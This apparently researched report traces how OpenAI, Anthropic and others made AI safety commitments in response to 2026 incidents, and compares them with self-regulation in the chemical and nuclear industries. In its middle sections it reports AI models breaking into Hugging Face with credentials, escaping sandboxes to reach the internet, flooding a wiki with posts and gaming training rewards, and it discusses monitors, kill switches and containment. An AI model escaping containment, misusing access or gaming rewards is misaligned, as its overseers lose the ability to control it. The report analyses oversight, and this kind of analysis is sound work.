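Both triggers had become public less than a month before OpenAI announced its August measures. The company played down the accident when it briefed reporters. Forlini reports that OpenAI denied the safeguards were a direct reaction to the break-in, while Axios paraphrases a weaker denial, that they were not *simply* a reaction. OpenAI's own text supports only the weaker denial.

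| Measure announced by 18 August | What prompted it, going by OpenAI's text |
|---|---|
| Halt to research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The break-in |
| Monitoring of all tool-using reinforcement learning and tests, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol | No single cause given, but Sol took part in the break-in |
| Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools | The Astra finding |
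| Strictest security for Astra and other cyber-related work | The Astra finding |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Both |
| Rewriting of the Preparedness Framework | The progress of upcoming models |

The break-in explains why the monitoring rule covers models as weak as Sol. The Astra finding doesn't, because OpenAI had rated Sol only "High", one level below Critical.

The dates of the two-week pause also suggest that the break-in prompted it. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on 18 August, without saying when it started or ended. If it was over by then, it had begun by 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The dates are inconclusive because some reporters treated the pause as still under way, and early results on Astra may have worried staff before the formal conclusion. But OpenAI's 26 August report lists delays to its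 most advanced reinforcement learning runs as part of its response to the break-in.

OpenAI had started tightening its standards before the scandal became public, but it did so in response to another accident. On 20 July, the day before it admitted its part in the break-in, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), explaining that it had paused staff access to a different model after failures that its tests had missed. That model had escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

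The written threshold would not have prevented the July break-in. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the rules for that level didn't apply to the models that attacked Hugging Face. One of them was a research prototype, which a company can easily overlook if it bases its rules mainly on what a model could do after release.

### Anthropic's pause

In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. The company was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company held that it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in the 186-page report. When OpenAI announced its pause four days later, Axios called the contrast a "script flip", because Anthropic had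 usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

The contrast was misleading. Anthropic revealed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it too had paused some reinforcement learning after the incidents. The pause covered higher-risk training environments for unreleased models and lasted "several weeks". Most of the training had resumed by the time of publication, so the pause must have begun before the risk report or at about the same time.

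Anthropic's two statements are compatible, since the risk report covered whether the company needed to pause its most capable models, and the pause affected only part of their training. But in mid-August the company gave readers the impression that it had carried on as normal. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also contrasted the disclosure with Anthropic's earlier position.

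| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; some other research | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; higher-risk reinforcement learning | All training, testing and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | "Several weeks" for training; briefly for internal tests | 20 September to 1 October |
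| What continued | Customer products and smaller runs | Other reinforcement learning and most development | ChatGPT and access for outside developers |
| When the public learned | 18 August, possibly after it ended | Tests: 30 July, a week after they stopped. Training: 31 August, after most had resumed | 25 September, while it was under way |

Neither company let outsiders follow its summer pause in training as it happened. OpenAI gave a length but no dates, and Anthropic gave only a rough length. Anthropic published a detailed account of its incidents more quickly, six days after finding them. OpenAI took 36 days from its first disclosure to its full report, although its case was more complicated. Fortune noted that when Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, OpenAI had added only seven bullet points to its original post.

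Anthropic also had no written rule that could have triggered its pause. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) points out that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had dropped its general pledge to pause in February. OpenAI's threshold required it to respond to the Astra finding, and the company told the public within a day. This is weak evidence that written thresholds lead to faster disclosure, since it compares only two companies, but it is what one would expect.

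Some of Anthropic's slowdowns came before any public incident. In February it discarded three days of a model's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. From April it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This transfer began more than three months before Anthropic discovered the break-ins, although Beijing Business Today (2026) presented it as a corrective measure taken after them. Anthropic described these measures in the same post as its response to the incidents, which made them easy to mistake for part of that response.

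### Deadlines for disclosing incidents

In September OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour because outsiders had exposed an incident it had kept quiet. On 4 September, a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters had reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

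OpenAI had some excuse for not having a reporting rule ready. The European code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of messages from AI agents does not clearly count as either. The company could still have told people about the wiki voluntarily.

By 18 September OpenAI had pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, and it revealed six more, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). This is one of the easier promises in the record to check, as long as someone can establish when the company found out about an incident. If OpenAI never reported an incident and nobody else discovered it, outsiders could not tell that the pledge had been broken. The wiki posts came to light only because researchers could rebuild the deleted pages from the site's edit history.

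### The second pause

The deadline was first tested within days, when an OpenAI model that was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI announced this on 25 September, five days after the escape, so it met even the shorter deadline.

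The company says in its incident report that it paused because of the escape. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead connects the pause to agents' unexpected activity on government websites. Both problems were public by the time of the pause, but only the escape has a "named" link to the pause.

The escape also tested the safeguards that OpenAI had announced in August. Monitoring worked much better than in July, when OpenAI's alert came nine days after the models began using Hugging Face credentials. This time the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to Beijing Business Today. That was well within the 30-minute target.

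Containment failed again, however, when the model reached the live internet during training, although monitoring caught it. OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had assumed both that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the upgrades since July had been insufficient. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had also failed.

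OpenAI tied the end of the September pause to conditions instead of a fixed period. It would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for other gaps. That is better safety practice than pausing for a set two weeks, which can end before the repairs are ready. But OpenAI itself decided when it had met the conditions, and the pause lasted 11 days. The company did not restart the run in which the escape had happened.

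In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described further controls. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe. A model must pass a review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release. These rules cover the research stage, where both escapes happened.

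### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of what the public knows about these controls comes from the companies, which embedded evaluators are meant to change. In September Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and permission to hear confidential information from employees. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access more generally. This fulfilled a promise in Amodei's September essay, which cites the Hugging Face incident, so the link to the break-in counts as "named".

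OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The September accord had included a request for outside assessment, and California sued OpenAI at about the same time as the announcement. Each event's link to the announcement is "timing only" at most.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
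| Who | Six METR staff; other evaluators get less access | Four organisations, each with an agreed scope |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports; other evaluators have more limited rights | They publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The value of the right to publish depends on what is redacted. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers may doubt that these redactions were narrow. But METR was still free to say that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which Anthropic probably would not have disclosed on its own.

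In August, OpenAI wrote that its earlier monitoring had focused on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and on staff use of its best models. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the outside testers began work. The two accounts may refer to different systems, but without the testers, nobody outside OpenAI would have had a reason to question the company's account.

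### Should the controls have come first?

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It had tested its sandbox beforehand, but the models got out through previously unknown flaws. A company that learns of a new danger ought to change its plans. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign, because it matters most that laboratories give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Other companies can also learn from an accident, as Anthropic did when it searched its own records.

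Critics replied that the companies could have foreseen the need for these controls. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but didn't use it on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat flattering, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors, knowing what happened. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring".

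OpenAI had left the usual protections off so that it could measure what the models could do. That is a reason to remove controls that block a model, since they would hide its abilities, but not to stop monitoring it, since monitoring wouldn't have changed the test result. OpenAI may have gone without monitoring because it would have taken a fifth of the computing power involved, but the company hasn't said so.

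Anthropic similarly admitted that it had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", in its security drive since April. It had mostly reviewed only samples of transcripts after the tests ended, and had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

The critics are therefore right about monitoring, which both companies already used elsewhere. Their case is weaker for the July escape, which depended on unknown flaws, than for September, when OpenAI knew that its models would look for a way out. The commentator Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead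 of ad hoc decisions, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### Record table

If a company carried out a measure before announcing it, the lag runs to the announcement.

| Trigger and date | Commitment and date | Lag | Link grade | What was promised | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, 21 July 2026 | OpenAI's emergency limits, same day | 0 days | Named | Strict controls on research systems during repairs | Replaced by lasting controls |
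| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | Anthropic's halt to cybersecurity tests, announced 30 July 2026 | 9 days | Named | No such tests until it had reviewed and secured them | Tests resumed by 31 August under new rules |
| Astra finding, 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's limits on Astra, same day | 0 days | Named | No work on Astra below a stricter security standard | Astra rated Critical on 1 September and since released |
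| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July; Astra finding, 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's pause and safeguards, 18 August 2026 | 28 days; 11 days | Named | Two-week training pause; alerts within 30 minutes | Pause over; alert target met in September |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July; Astra finding, 7 August 2026 | Rewriting of the Preparedness Framework, 18 August 2026 | 28 days; 11 days | Named | Rules covering both training and release | Safety cases and staged reviews in place by November |
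| Anthropic's incidents, 30 July; UK institute's report, 4 August 2026 | Anthropic's training pause, announced 31 August 2026 | 32 days; 27 days | Named | No higher-risk reinforcement learning until monitoring was ready | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| Report on the wiki posts, 4 September 2026 | OpenAI's promise of disclosure rules, 5 September; deadlines by 18 September | 1 day; up to 14 days | Named | Disclosure of incidents within six to twelve days | Met for the escape of 20 September |
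| Escape of 20 September 2026, public on 25 September | OpenAI's second pause, announced 25 September 2026 | 0 days | Named | No training, testing or tool use for top models until repairs passed tests | Ended 1 October |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | METR staff inside Anthropic, 15 October 2026 | 86 days | Named | Employee-like access; no veto over reports | First assessment published in November, with redactions |
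| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | OpenAI's embedded evaluators, mid-November 2026 | About seven weeks | Timing only | Access for four organisations, which publish independently | First phase under way |

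## Commitments made with no visible trigger

Of the commitments dated so far, only Google's short-lived ethics council of March 2019 had no visible trigger, partly because a search organised around scandals, lawsuits and bills mostly finds commitments that followed one. Testing whether pressure affects how well companies keep their commitments requires a comparison with commitments made without it. If companies weakened half of the promises they made after scandals, for example, pressure might be to blame, or they might weaken half of everything they promise.

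The eight commitments most likely to have been unprompted came from four companies, and Anthropic made four of them. They aren't a random sample, so they don't show how common unprompted commitments are. A commitment made soon after a scandal may still have been unprompted, since most of the eight could easily have followed soon after one by chance.

### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any piece of writing, but released only a small version. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It promised to discuss the decision publicly again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

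No scandal, leak or bill explains why OpenAI decided to withhold the full model in February 2019. People had worried about online disinformation since the 2016 US election, but a concern more than two years old can't explain the timing. OpenAI had also announced its intention in its April 2018 charter, where it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. Most of the pressure from other researchers was to release the model so that they could check the work.

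Some critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI announced a new for-profit arm 25 days later, and the headlines about a dangerous AI may have helped its search for investors. OpenAI also gave up little by withholding the model, since by August two researchers at Brown University had built one of the same size with about $50,000 worth of computing. The link grade is still "none", because a desire for attention is a motive rather than a trigger.

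### The first three safety frameworks

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into safety levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and requires stronger protection at each higher level. Anthropic said it adopted the policy because more capable models would bring catastrophic risks. It also hoped that other AI companies would adopt similar policies and compete to solve safety problems.

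The British government's request for safety policies came that same month, and the Bletchley summit opened 43 days after Anthropic published. Anthropic's board had to approve the policy, and the evaluator ARC Evals (later METR) had advised on it, so the request probably came too late to have prompted it. The White House pledges of July 2023 are a more plausible influence, since they came 60 days before the policy and also dealt with testing. But they contained no danger thresholds and no promise to pause. Because the policy went so far beyond what governments had asked for, it doesn't look like an attempt to preempt regulation. The summit may still have affected the publication date, and the grade is "timing only".

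OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, 31 days after its board fired Sam Altman and set off a staff revolt that brought him back. The company had already announced its Preparedness team and the planned policy on 26 October, three weeks before the firing, so the crisis could at most have influenced a detail, such as the clause that lets the board reverse management's decisions about a model.

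The company said it acted because research on catastrophic risks had fallen far short of what was needed, but it announced the plan in a post about its contributions to the Bletchley summit. The framework doesn't cite the summit as a reason, so the link is classed as "attributed". An attributed link is enough to count the framework as a reactive commitment, so it is excluded from the comparison group.

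Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company said it aimed to spot dangerous abilities before they could do harm. Jan Leike posted his criticism of OpenAI the same day, but this was a coincidence, since DeepMind could not have written the framework in response.

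The nearest plausible trigger is the Seoul summit, which came four days after Google published its framework. Governments had announced at Bletchley that South Korea would host the next meeting, so Google had months of notice. Companies usually see a text before the day they sign it, and Google may well have known that it was about to promise a framework. Because it published first, it had already kept that promise when it signed. Its two main rivals had also published frameworks by then. The grade is "timing only", and Google's framework is a weaker candidate for a commitment with no visible trigger than Anthropic's policy.

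### Claude's constitution

On 22 January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. An earlier version was a list of separate principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the company made the change because explaining its intentions should do more to give a model good values during training. Most of the constitution is about what Claude should do, but Anthropic also makes some promises about its own conduct. It aims to keep all its other training and guidance consistent with the document, and undertakes to be open about the ways Claude's behaviour departs from it. Models built for specialised uses are partly exempt.

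A leak occurred about eight weeks earlier, at the end of November 2025, when a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its intended character, which people called the "soul document". Amanda Askell, who led the work at Anthropic, soon confirmed that the company had trained Claude on such a document and said that it intended to publish a full version.

If Askell was right about the plan, the leak didn't cause the publication, but it may have hastened it, because people were already reading and quoting an unofficial copy. This report therefore classifies the leak's effect as "timing only". The publication also came in the week of the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Amodei was speaking and where companies like to have something to announce.

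### The restriction on Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, a restriction that its own safety framework didn't require. Its tests had shown that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

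A leak preceded this announcement too. On 26 March, 12 days earlier, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of the model where anyone could read it. The draft already contained the plan to start with a small group of users and give defenders a head start, which is evidence that the plan was not a reaction to the leak. According to the draft, the model was also very expensive to run, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to limit access.

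Governments don't seem to have forced the decision either, so the grade is "none". The White House's plan to review new models became public on 4 May, four weeks after the announcement, and Mythos probably helped prompt it.

That grade refers to outside events. OpenAI's limits on Astra count as reactive because the company gave a test result as the reason, and by the same rule Anthropic was reacting to its tests of Mythos. But a test result known only inside a company puts no public pressure on it. Mythos, like GPT-2, therefore belongs with the unprompted cases when the question is whether pressure produces worse commitments.

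Both are also temporary limits on releasing a model, so they are a poor comparison for frameworks that companies mean to keep for years. The best available comparison for those frameworks is Anthropic's 2023 policy, even though it came six weeks before a summit.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The code requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

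OpenAI's models had done the reverse in the Hugging Face break-in. The draft appeared six to ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed this, in the same month as the wiki incident, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay. The draft's content fits those events well.

Microsoft's code also fits what the company was saying beforehand. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called for a "humanist superintelligence" that stays under human control, and the code's title echoes his phrase. The summer's incidents may have sharpened the rule about failing a task, but nobody outside Microsoft can tell without earlier drafts, so the link between the incidents and the code is "timing only".

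The draft probably doesn't count as a commitment yet. Microsoft was not using it in training when it was published, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

### Anthropic's release pause

Amodei disclosed several separate restraints in his essay of 30 November 2026, and some reports conflated them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six-week delay as a delay to a model's release. The delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, which Anthropic moved from November to January for its next model. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) both treat the release pause as a separate measure.

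The release pause lasts until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen users' requests and models' answers for dangerous content. The company had also limited its staff's use of one new model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring.

Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that all existing Claude models stayed on sale and smaller-scale research continued. Amodei expects that research to make up part of the lost time, but far from all of it.

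ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports Amodei's denial that an incident was to blame, but that denial covers only the pretraining delay. He attributed the release pause to the company's finding that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Some kind of test result therefore prompted the pause, but he didn't say when Anthropic obtained it.

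Rojas reports that Anthropic last released new models on 9 November. The pause probably began after that, during a three-week period with many possible triggers.

| Possible trigger | Days before the essay | How well it fits the release pause |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm elections, 3 November | 27 | Made a federal law likelier, but nobody was asking for this measure |
| METR's report on faster progress, 5 November | 25 | Fits the 14-day waiting period better |
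| Critics' joint statement, 18 November | 12 | Attacked the company's safety reputation in general |
| Stock market listing and street protest, 19 November | 11 | Protesters wanted a ban on self-improving AI |
| Leaked staff fears about unreleased models, 24 November | 6 | Close on release, but the fears were mostly about control |
| Rumours of a breakthrough against encryption, 28–29 November | 1–2 | Would be a reason to hold a model back, but unconfirmed |

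The leak is the strongest of these. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some staff wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills about the pretraining delay for the same article, so the company had decided on the delay before the article was published. The release pause may also predate the article. Its stated purpose is to stop customers misusing a model, while Mills's sources mostly feared that the models would escape control. The limit on internal use addresses that fear more directly.

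The critics' statement came the day before the listing. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts the company's safety branding with its effort to build AI that can improve itself. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on 19 November, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. A company in that position has reason to announce something, and Amodei could have held back news of an existing pause until it was useful.

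None of this establishes a link, and the grade is "timing only". The case is doubtful because it has too many candidate triggers, whereas the GPT-2 case had hardly any.

### Why commit when nobody is pushing?

The founders' beliefs are the most obvious explanation. Amodei and Jack Clark worked on GPT-2 and its release at OpenAI, then left to help found Anthropic, so some of the same people were behind five of the eight commitments. Amodei dates his work on AI risks to 2016. Beliefs that old can explain why a company is inclined to make commitments, but not why it made one in a particular month.

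These commitments are also hard to separate from self-interest. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no real choice, in ways outsiders can't easily see. Any case graded "none" could be one in which the company had no real choice.

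Test results explain the timing of these commitments better. OpenAI held back GPT-2 after seeing how well it wrote, and Anthropic restricted Mythos after seeing what it could break into. But test results don't determine how a company responds, and another company with the same results might have sold Mythos with a warning.

Such restraint could help a company compete for staff and customers, and if Amodei is right about how recruits spread good practices, other companies would then copy it. Among the first frameworks, OpenAI's came 90 days after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's came 151 days after OpenAI's. That order is consistent with copying, but summits explain the dates at least as well.

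There is also some evidence that safety measures help a company keep its staff. After OpenAI's August pause, Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more of the company's researchers would have left without the pause. Mowshowitz broadly likes the mechanism Amodei describes, but suspects that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about, leading rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

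ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November essay announcing its delay, less than two weeks after the company had raised $81 billion. Other news may have moved the price, and a single day proves little, but given the rise, the delay was not obviously a sacrifice. The new money would also have made it easier to afford.

The last explanation is that companies want their commitments to become the template for later laws. Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026) lists safety as "a universal practice backstopped by law" among the company's goals. Amodei presents the November measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the law he proposes. In September, he had called on governments to make Anthropic's rivals match its promise on embedded evaluators. Anthropic pursued a milder version of the same aim with its constitution, which it released under a licence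 that lets anyone reuse it without permission.

Setting a template differs from preemption because the company wants the law to pass. It can still be self-interested, since a company that already meets a standard loses little when the standard becomes compulsory, while its rivals have to catch up. Amodei's essay is better evidence of sincerity than most because he asks for more than Anthropic already does, including a much longer waiting period for new models. He also wrote that states should remain free to go beyond a federal law in most areas, a stricter position than the one in the draft bill Anthropic had circulated in October.

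Each company's own test results, interpreted by people who already took the risks seriously, are enough to explain the GPT-2 and Mythos decisions. The 2023 policy needs a further explanation, because Anthropic had no alarming result to point to at the time. Anthropic wrote that it hoped others would follow, and a wish to set a standard fits both the policy's content and its publication shortly before governments met to discuss one.

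### Record table

The lags and link grades refer to the nearest plausible outside trigger. They ignore the companies' own test results.

| Trigger and date | Commitment and date | Lag | Link grade | What was promised | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None visible | OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 14 February 2019 | – | None | No full release for the time being; a public review in six months | Completed with the full release on 5 November 2019 |
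| British government's request, September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 19 September 2023 | Under three weeks | Timing only | Safety levels with matching safeguards; a pause if safeguards fell behind | In force, but without the pause pledge since February 2026 |
| British government's request, September 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 18 December 2023 | About three months | Attributed | Risk ratings that limit release and further development | Under revision since August 2026 |
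| Seoul summit, 21 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 17 May 2024 | 4 days before the summit | Timing only | Tests for critical capability levels, with plans to reduce the risks | In force, with revisions |
| Leak of Claude's "soul document", end of November 2025 | Claude's constitution, 22 January 2026 | About eight weeks | Timing only | Training consistent with the document; openness about departures from it | In use for general-access models |
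| None visible; the leaked draft of 26 March 2026 already contained the plan | Restricted access to Mythos, 7 April 2026 | – | None | No general sale; early access for defenders | A later version, Mythos 5.2, publicly available since 9 November |
| OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, 21 July 2026 | Microsoft's draft code of conduct, September 2026 | Six to ten weeks | Timing only | Models that accept shutdown and fail a task sooner than break rules | Still a draft; revision due to guide development from 2027 |
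| Leaked staff fears, 24 November 2026 | Anthropic's release pause, announced 30 November 2026 | 6 days | Timing only | No general release of new frontier models until misuse classifiers improve | In force |

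## Are commitments made under pressure less rigorous?

Google's 2018 pledge on weapons and OpenAI's 2026 promise to raise security alerts within 30 minutes both followed bad publicity, but only OpenAI's contains a number that an auditor could check. Hand-picked cases like these can support either answer. No study seems to have scored AI companies' pressured and unprompted commitments on the same scale. The best evidence comes from older industries, and from audits of AI companies that happen to separate early commitments from late ones.

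### Promises to obey the Clean Air Act

The closest direct test is *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), in which Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to policing themselves under the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy. If a company finds its own violation, reports it promptly, corrects it and acts to prevent a repeat, the agency can reduce or waive the punitive part of the fine.

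A facility could make that commitment without changing its behavior. Short and Toffel therefore tested when committing led to better compliance practices and records. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and also if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

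Threats and inspections both put pressure on a facility, but at different times. A threat comes before the commitment, and the facility can end it by committing. The facility then has less reason to spend money on the improvements it promised. Inspectors keep coming after the commitment, so they may catch a facility that has changed nothing. If they also visit its competitors, a facility that pays for improvements is less likely to lose business to one that doesn't.

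Short and Toffel also argue that companies obey rules partly because they think they should, and that regulators can strengthen or weaken this sense of duty. A manager who volunteers may come to see self-policing as the facility's own policy, while one who signs under threat may see it as a way to keep regulators away.

Regulators did not threaten or inspect facilities at random. The threatened facilities may have been more reluctant from the start, in which case they would have done less even without the threat. This objection is weaker for inspections, because regulators tend to inspect facilities with bad records more often, and those facilities followed through less. Any such bias should therefore have made inspections look less effective than they were.

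The facilities all made much the same promise, so the study can't show whether threatened companies make weaker promises. AI companies, by contrast, usually write their own. The distinction between threats and inspections is still useful for AI. A week of bad press works like a threat, because a company can often end it with an announcement. An embedded evaluator is more like an inspector. California's SB 53 also applies mainly after a company has made its promise, by fining developers that break their published frameworks, although it doesn't provide for routine inspections.

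### Early and late joiners

A company can also wait to commit until others have. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho studied this in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (2010). They examined the Climate Challenge, a late-1990s programme in which American electricity companies agreed with the US Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Companies chose their own targets and faced no penalty for missing them.

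Overall, the programme's participants did not cut emissions significantly more than companies that stayed out. But early joiners cut them more than late joiners, whose cooperation Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe as largely symbolic. A company that joined late could benefit from the reputation that earlier members had earned for the programme.

In the Climate Challenge, early joiners had faced more political pressure from their states than late joiners, so the evidence on late joiners doesn't show that pressured commitments are hollow. This pattern fits Maxwell and colleagues' model of preemption, since companies facing a likely law gain most from showing that a voluntary approach works. Late joiners could then free-ride on them. Whether a commitment was late therefore doesn't show whether it was made under pressure, and audits of AI companies mostly record only which commitments were late.

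### After Bhopal and Three Mile Island

The American chemical industry came under pressure after gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. Its trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The association adopted the codes in the late 1980s and made them a condition of membership, but for years it did not require outsiders to check whether members followed them.

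In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical firms. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because companies can use membership as cover.

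Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger supports this for pollution but not for accidents. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) estimated that plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds.

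Responsible Care therefore seems to have worked best against the kind of failure that prompted it. Self-interest probably helped, since an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A commitment made in response to a disaster can include strict rules for preventing a similar one but weak rules for everything else it covers.

The American nuclear industry built a stronger system more quickly. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, and by December the electricity companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees describes the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Teams that included engineers from other companies inspected and graded each plant every year or two. Chief executives learned at a closed meeting how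 their plants compared with the others, and the industry's own insurer considered the grades when it set premiums.

Both industries had suffered a notorious accident and feared new laws, so the amount of pressure can't explain why their programmes differed so much. INPO inspected its members, and a bad grade had consequences. It was also backed by a federal regulator that could close a plant. In 1987 the regulator shut down Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, which had criticised the plant for years, then pressed the owner's board for changes in senior management, after which senior executives left.

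The nuclear companies also had less reason to cheat. Most were local monopolies and lost no customers by sharing what they learned. Another serious accident anywhere could have closed all their plants, which is why Rees called his book *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO's effect is still hard to measure because every operator joined, its reports are confidential, and the regulator tightened its own rules in the same years.

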